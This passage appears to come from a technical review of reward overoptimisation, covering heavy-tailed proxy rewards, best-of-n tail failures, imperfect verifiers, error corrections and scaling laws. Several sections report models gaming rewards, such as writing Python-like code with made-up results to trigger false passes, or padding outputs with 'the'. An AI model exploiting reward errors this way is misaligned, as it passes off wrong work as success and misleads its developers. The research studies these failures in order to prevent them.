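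A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n for the heaviest-tailed errors from 12 to 32. In another 12 cells, the spread of Gaussian errors depended on quality. When the worst outputs had the widest errors, best-of-n declined in four of six cells, including one where the ranking accuracy was 83%. These simulations used the error distributions that the theory assumes, so they cannot show whether real reward models make such errors.

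### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect training from extreme scores if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, even though outputs with such scores are rare under the reference policy. Heavy-tailed here means that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

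Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Because the outputs made more likely each score at least t, the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability t⁻³, and c = 10. When t = 1,000, the new policy scores above t 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. When t = 1,000,000, it does so 0.001% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If the reference policy instead scored above t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would stay near 10 however high the threshold.

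Almost all of the policy's outputs come from the same distribution as before, so the true reward hardly changes unless it is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The formula for the tilted posterior also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β), is then infinite at every β, so the objective has no optimum.

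The result can hold even when errors depend on the true reward, but it requires scores with no upper limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, giving 1% of the probability to extreme outputs can raise the average score by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues accept that a model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they are concerned with rewards that reach large enough values to behave that way in practice.

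Limiting the scores, for example with the sigmoid function, closes this loophole in the KL penalty, but best-of-n would still choose the same outputs, so their quality would start to decline at the same n.

Training also won't necessarily find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow if the KL penalty is fixed. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. To show that it can happen, they trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training, but the proxy reward still passed a billion as the outputs filled up with "the".

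Kwa and colleagues prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors, but it requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. Independent errors cancel in the tilted posterior, as an unrelated spurious feature does in Gans's model, so the true rewards have the same distribution as if the reward had been correct. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward rises without limit as β falls, if it has no upper bound. But the errors cancel only if the average of exp(e/β) is finite, and for Laplace errors of scale b, this requires β to be greater than b. As β falls to b, the average true reward approaches the plateau that Gui and colleagues found for best-of-n.

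### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They plotted Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, and both models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The scores were close to a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

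They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models, though a search over so many possible sequences can easily miss the worst ones.

A reward can be unsafe even when its scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that other researchers had observed overoptimisation against reward models, and they suspect that errors depend on true quality. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for mediocre outputs, whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and there is no error for other outputs. Errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the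 mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because higher quality still raises scores within the mediocre group, but the true reward stops rising in either case.

Gui and colleagues measured how often the answers that real reward models ranked highest were correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. With the question included, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy.

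The only clear decline occurred when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The tail excess for the top 1% was +5.4 points with the question and −3.1 without it. The missing question may not be the cause, because removing it also moved the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", there was no longer a clear decline.

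Their widest test used public data with 32 responses to each prompt, written by four language models. It covered 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, 59 had a positive tail excess for the top eighth of responses. The six negative ones were all on MBPP+:

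| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Tail failures were rare across the five tasks but affected almost half of the reward models on code. Only Eurus-7B met the researchers' strict test for a rise followed by a fall. A best n of 1 means any selection by score made results worse.

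The results also weaken the case against average measures. All six failing models had a ranking accuracy close to or below chance, so an ordinary accuracy test on code would have caught them. Gui and colleagues calculated different measures on half of the prompts and compared how well each predicted where a cap on n would help on the other half. Between a case where the cap helped and one where it didn't, tail excess assigned the higher risk to the first 98% of the time and low ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. This public data contains no clear example of a reward that ranks well overall but fails at the top, although the theory and simulations show that this can happen.

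The reward model Starling 7B-alpha failed on code even though its scores had looked safely light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, which shows why the distribution of scores cannot replace labels. In the comparison by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the highest scores did not help predict failure. This is a problem for *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which uses the shape of the score distribution, without labels, to decide how cautiously to select. Gui and colleagues could not test this method directly because their data lacked the normalised scores it needs. *Best-of-Tails* also uses "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Kwa and colleagues mean that a few outputs have enormous scores.

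Tail calibration also depends on which policy wrote the outputs. On MBPP+, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points for responses by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 for responses by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five failing models also changed sign between policies. The incorrect programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors and include documentation. If a policy learns to write polished code during training, tail calibration that was good at the start could therefore become poor.

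We can conclude less about training than about best-of-n from the rarity of failures. With 32 responses per prompt, the data provide little evidence about outputs rarer than the top 3%, but training with a low β can put most of the probability on much rarer outputs. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check, so the results don't cover essays, advice or most conversation.

### Errors among good and excellent outputs

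Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study the same problem for the tilted posterior. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that proxy scores are too, and that equally good outputs always get the same score. Under these assumptions, the average true reward after training is

∫ Q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

This is the best-of-n identity with exponential weights in place of n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the same for every proxy that meets the assumptions, so we can compare the damage from different errors at the same distance from the reference policy. The table shows the formula's results for proxies that reverse the order of part of the range and rank the rest correctly.

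| Temperature | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed | Top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Reversing the ranking of the lower-scoring half of outputs soon stops affecting performance, but reversing the ranking of the top half makes performance rise and then fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs, and that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough for effective training.

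The last column suggests that some errors among the highest scores matter much more than others, a distinction they don't make. Confusing excellent outputs with very good ones does little harm, because every output in the top tenth has a true reward of at least 0.9. Severe losses occur only when a poor output gets a top score, as output e did in Wahi's example. "Ranking the best outputs correctly" therefore has to include keeping poor outputs out of the top ranks. Even that is enough only when optimisation is strong. If only the top tenth is in the right order and everything below it is reversed, the average true reward is 0.64 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 0.01.

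Labels for the highest-scoring outputs are hard to collect, since a developer who wants 100 outputs from the top 1% must first sample about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues used responses from stronger models instead. Their reward was a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, then refined them by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria that distinguished the two. A smaller model checked each output against the list.

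Refining with one pair from a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with one pair from a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave a fairly direct test of the theory:

| Rubric | Accuracy on better responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate after training, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair from the weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair from the strong model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
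| Four pairs from the strong model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so they can fall below 50%. The win rate is the share of comparisons with Qwen3-8B that the trained model won, as judged by GPT-4.1. The pair from the strong model produced a larger accuracy gain on better responses, a smaller gain on weaker responses, and a better policy. The same was true of the win rates on general and financial prompts.

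The last two rows fit the theory less well. Adding responses from several models slightly lowered accuracy on better responses and raised it on weaker ones, yet the trained policy improved. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences. However, scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts. The "better responses" were ordinary samples from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one being trained, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the rubrics ranked the policy's own top outputs.

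## What do a verifier's false passes and false failures do?

Unlike a judge that outputs probabilities, a verifier that only passes or fails outputs gives every passing output the same top score. The result of strong optimisation therefore depends on how many of the passing outputs are correct. A *false pass* accepts a wrong output, and a *false failure* rejects a correct one.

### How much does a pass prove?

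Suppose 10% of the reference policy's outputs for a prompt are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 90 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so 67% of passing outputs are correct. On a harder prompt, where only 1% of outputs are correct, 9 correct and about 50 wrong ones pass, so only 15% of passing outputs are correct, even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

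Bayes' rule explains the difference:

odds of being correct after a pass = odds before × (true-pass rate / false-pass rate)

A correct output is 18 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one (0.90/0.05). A pass therefore raises the odds that an output is correct from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1 on the easier prompt, but from 1 to 99 to only 18 to 99 on the harder one. When the false-pass rate is small, reducing it helps much more than reducing false failures. On the easier prompt, eliminating every false failure would raise the share of correct outputs among those that pass from 67% to 69%, while halving the false-pass rate would raise it to 80%.

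The same shares are the limit of training at low β. With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the weight of every passing output by exp(1/β) and leaves failing outputs alone. If a share q of the reference policy's outputs pass, their share under the tilted posterior is

q exp(1/β) / (q exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

The total probability of passing outputs approaches 1 as β falls. Outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the limit is the reference policy conditional on a pass. On the easier prompt, q is 0.135, and passing outputs already have 99.97% of the probability at β = 0.1. Accuracy is then 67%, and lowering β further cannot raise it.

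Calibrating the reward would not raise this ceiling either, because all passing outputs on the same prompt would still get the same reward. The reward for a pass would be 0.67 on the easier prompt and 0.15 on the harder one, instead of 1 on both. This would narrow the gap between passing and failing, which has the same effect as raising β.

### Resampling until an output passes

Resampling until an output passes also samples from the reference policy conditional on a pass, so it has the same ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They used the original unit tests from two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger test suites to judge correctness. Among solutions that passed the original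 tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suites. For some models, even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of returned answers that are wrong grows with the number of attempts. This share is constant for any one prompt, but easy prompts get a pass early, so later passes come mostly from hard ones. If half of all prompts are like the easier one above and half are like the harder one, 49% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Once every prompt has a passing answer, 59% of the returned answers are wrong.

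More attempts still produce more correct answers, so the best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. The study had no false failures, which would mainly have increased the number of attempts needed.

### Redrawn and fixed errors

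The 67% ceiling assumes that the verifier gives an output the same verdict every time. If it instead errs independently at each check, training depends on an output's expected reward, which is 0.90 for every correct output and 0.05 for every wrong one. The tilt then multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(0.85/β), and no wrong output keeps a high reward because of one lucky verdict. The table shows the share of correct outputs under the tilted posterior when errors are fixed for each output and when they are independent at each check.

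| Temperature | Easier prompt, fixed errors | Easier prompt, redrawn errors | Harder prompt, fixed errors | Harder prompt, redrawn errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 21% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| β = 0.2 | 64% | 89% | 14% | 41% |
| β = 0.1 | 67% | 99.8% | 15% | 98% |
| β close to 0 | 67% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

A verifier's errors can be redrawn each time it checks an output, or fixed for each output. At identical error rates, the two kinds give almost the same result under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, redrawn errors become harmless, while fixed errors limit accuracy. Most unit tests and answer matchers make fixed errors, because they are ordinary programs that give the same output the same verdict every time.

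Fixed errors can do more damage than the table shows if training only approximates the tilted posterior. On the easier prompt, a third of the passing outputs are wrong. A policy that produced only these wrong outputs would still earn the maximum reward, and at β = 0.1, dropping the correct outputs would increase the KL penalty by only 0.11 units of reward.

### When does a noisy verifier reverse learning?

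For redrawn errors, the answer depends on one number, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. In the example above J is 0.85. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive its role in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of outputs from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In their simplest model, if p is the probability of a wrong output, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards, then

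rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

The direction in which p tends to change depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong outputs gradually disappear. If it is zero, p has no systematic tendency to change, and if it is negative, wrong outputs take over. The tilted posterior has the same threshold at J = 0, since it multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(J/β). A KL penalty can therefore slow or limit the damage from a negative J, but it cannot make such a verifier useful.

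Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with no KL penalty, randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
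| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The reversal is clear, although part of the collapse may come from long responses that hit the length limit and automatically failed. The evidence is weaker for Rad and colleagues' claim that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result. With J = 0.3, accuracy was still well below that of the clean run when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and they take no position on where it would have ended.

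False passes also did more harm than false failures at the same J. The equation above explains this better than the paper does. At an accuracy of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 in the run with only false failures and 0.44 in the run with only false passes, so learning should start more than twice as fast with only false failures. The paper links the result to its formulas for late training, but those wrongly predict faster progress when there are no false failures.

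J is negative when a verifier passes wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Few verifiers do this overall, but it can happen on individual prompts. If the answer key for a prompt is wrong, correct answers always fail and wrong answers that match the key pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong.

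Training can still improve a model when the verdicts on some prompts are reversed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, compared with 76% under clean rewards. If training had produced a separate tilted posterior for each prompt, the model would have favoured wrong answers on 40% of them. It apparently generalised from the other 60%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance for reversed rewards depends on the model.

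J can also fall as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside training in which a model-based verifier accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers but 83% of a strong generator's. With the strong generator, J is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of correct answers.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The danger of a fixed error depends on whether the affected outputs share a feature that the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can determine the true answer. With an accurate verifier, their two main models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, improved from about 20% to about 90% of answers correct. The researchers then added one error at a time to the verifier.

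| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false failures | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Correct answers in a common format fail | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Correct answers in English fail | Much slower learning, then recovery |
| Wrong answers close to the right one pass | Plateau below the clean result |
| Any output containing "Certainly" passes | Plateau below the clean result |
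| Any output containing "python" passes | Collapse to near zero |

The models avoided false failures by changing how they wrote their answers. When English answers failed, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both could then be rewarded for correct arithmetic.

False passes let the models earn reward without correct arithmetic. When the word "Certainly" triggered a false pass, the model usually added it to valid reasoning, but nearly every output then passed, so the model learned little more from training. When "python" was the trigger, the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

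The tilted posterior would not have collapsed like this. If 20% of outputs were correct and a tenth of the wrong ones contained "python", J would be 0.9 and at least 71% of passing outputs would be correct. But training a neural network changes tendencies that many outputs share, not the probability of each output separately. Writing "python" earned a reward every time, while working through the sum earned one only when the answer was right. Training therefore favoured the trick on every prompt, whereas the tilt would have kept the original ratio of correct to wrong outputs among those that passed.

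Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common before training and tended to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse, whereas phrases that tended to appear in correct answers usually led to a plateau. If a phrase was rare and mostly appeared in wrong answers, training on the correct part of the reward usually made it rarer still, so the error had little effect.

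Error rates alone could not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Weak test suites do not always lead to such exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests for MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. False passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. A model cannot easily memorise which long programs pass by luck, so fixed errors without a recognisable pattern can act more like errors that are redrawn at random on each check.

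### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can try to allow for it during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel that receives the true reward R, either 0 or 1, and sometimes flips it. With a false-pass rate ρ₀ and a false-failure rate ρ₁, the verdict v has the expected value

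E[v | R] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R

The number in brackets is J. Their *backward correction* inverts the formula and trains on (v − ρ₀)/J. With the rates from the first example, a pass counts as 1.12 and a failure as −0.06. These values average to 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. The correction needs both error rates, and it amplifies random variation when J is small. At J = 0.1, it multiplies the difference between a pass and a failure by ten.

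The *forward correction* needs only the false-failure rate, ρ₁. It multiplies each output's contribution to the policy gradient by ρ₁ if the output passed and by ρ₁ − 1 if it failed. With ρ₁ = 0.1, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The weight averages zero for correct outputs and −J for wrong ones, so training makes wrong outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

Both corrections treat all passes alike, so neither distinguishes wrong outputs that pass from correct ones. The backward correction shifts and stretches the reward, and the forward weights are the verdict minus a constant, v − (1 − ρ₁). In a plain policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Under Cai and colleagues' noise model, uncorrected verdicts would therefore still push the policy in the right direction on average, but more weakly. Egashira and colleagues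 similarly describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

Cai and colleagues added an *appeals mechanism* to estimate the false-failure rate during training. A small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random sample of the outputs that a rule-based verifier has failed. Suppose the rules pass 300 outputs and fail 700, and TinyV overturns 7 of the 70 failures it rechecks. If TinyV's judgements are right, this suggests that about 70 of the 700 failures are false. If all 300 passes are also correct, there are about 370 correct outputs, and the false-failure rate is about 70/370, or 19%.

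The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training with different rewards.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
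| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved on plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. However, overturning false failures on appeal, without the correction, lowered accuracy for three of the four models, so it is doubtful that the gains came from dealing with false failures. The correction also replaces GRPO's usual normalisation with fixed weights. If all the outputs in a group fail, GRPO does not update on them, but the forward correction makes all of them less likely. In a test with artificial noise, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave the forward correction a wrong estimate of the false-failure rate.

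Cai and colleagues also tried errors that depended on an answer's format. The false-pass rate was 20% for all formats, while the false-failure rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for others. A fixed function of the text decided each flip, so identical outputs always got the same verdict. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%. But the false passes had no pattern that the model could learn, so the experiment did not test the most dangerous kind of error, which is a false pass that a model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors. They also report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when the correction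 used the true error rates.

### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information about correctness. The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero for a random reward, so neither the tilted posterior nor Rad and colleagues' equation predicts any improvement.

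Later controls showed that the finding applied less widely, but did not establish its cause. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. One explanation is clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a probability, which may strengthen reasoning habits the model already has. *Spurious Rewards* favoured this explanation because Qwen often solves maths problems by writing code. Other researchers found that the clipping effect was too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

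Memorisation is another possibility. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards causes the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are also very sensitive to prompt wording, which can change the baseline from which researchers measure improvement.

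*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how far a model's earlier training has gone. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but random rewards still did little. Among checkpoints from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Random rewards could not have taught these models which answers were right, so their ability to reach that accuracy must have come from the earlier training.

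An improvement after training is therefore poor evidence that the verifier was accurate, unless a comparable run with random rewards does worse. The same concern applies to Cai and colleagues' results, because three of their four models derive from Qwen and their benchmarks include MATH-500. The concern is weaker for their Llama model, which showed the smallest gain from the forward correction over plain rules.

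### Errors in professional test suites

Even carefully reviewed test suites can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real change to open-source software and reviewed by three engineers before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

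Most of these flaws cause false failures. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the task description, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning used knowledge of the software's release notes. If developers used such tests as a reward, training could favour remembered details over good programming.

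OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, many tests were too strict, but some were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

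These audits covered benchmarks, not the rewards that OpenAI uses for training, so they don't establish error rates for post-training. The first audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because it selected tasks that a model often failed. False passes are harder to notice than false failures, because a wrong solution that passes looks like success, while a good model that keeps failing gives a developer a reason to investigate.

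## What happens when models are trained against imperfect rewards?

Detecting that a score has gone wrong requires a better score to compare it with. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but measuring overoptimisation precisely would take more of them than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

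Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Two short formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and R is the gain in gold score, then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The number a sets how fast the gold score rises, and b sets how soon it bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, fitting a and b separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

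Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy size, while b shrank as the proxy grew. A small change in b has a large effect on the peak because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1, for example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79, and the KL divergence at the peak from about 7 to about 20.

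More data also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one for the height of the peak, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theoretical model, the gain in gold reward can never exceed

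σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit. More data raises it slowly: with p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds 11%. For the smallest proxy, the measured peaks fit log M almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain.

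Gao and colleagues also report two surprising results. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Was the fault one of calibration?

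The proxies in this experiment were miscalibrated by design. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring output as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly equal, so the labels didn't show how confident the gold model was. Gao and colleagues later corrected the scale of the proxy scores using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence.

That correction could not have prevented the decline, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change which outputs best-of-n picks, and the gold score fell under best-of-n too. The identity that Gui and colleagues use implies that, at least for some prompts, the average gold score must drop somewhere as outputs rank higher under the proxy. So the proxies must have ranked some worse outputs above better ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxies' training data.

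A gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. The experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, and if they make some of the same errors, the gold score would miss some of the damage. Conversely, strongly optimised outputs may be unlike the gold model's training data, so part of the measured decline could be the gold model's own error. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that a peak exists than of where it would fall for a real policy judged by people.

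### Preference training without a reward model

Some methods, such as DPO, the best known, fit the policy directly to preference pairs. The tilted posterior implies a reward of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, and DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels, so training can adjust π until the implied rewards predict the recorded choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

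As the KL divergence grew, the win rates rose and then fell, much like Gao and colleagues' gold scores. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with the weakest pull towards the reference policy usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Training had used each pair at most once by then, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The smallest model declined soonest, and models trained with IPO declined least.

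Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these fits don't show that the reinforcement learning formula's logarithm is needed.

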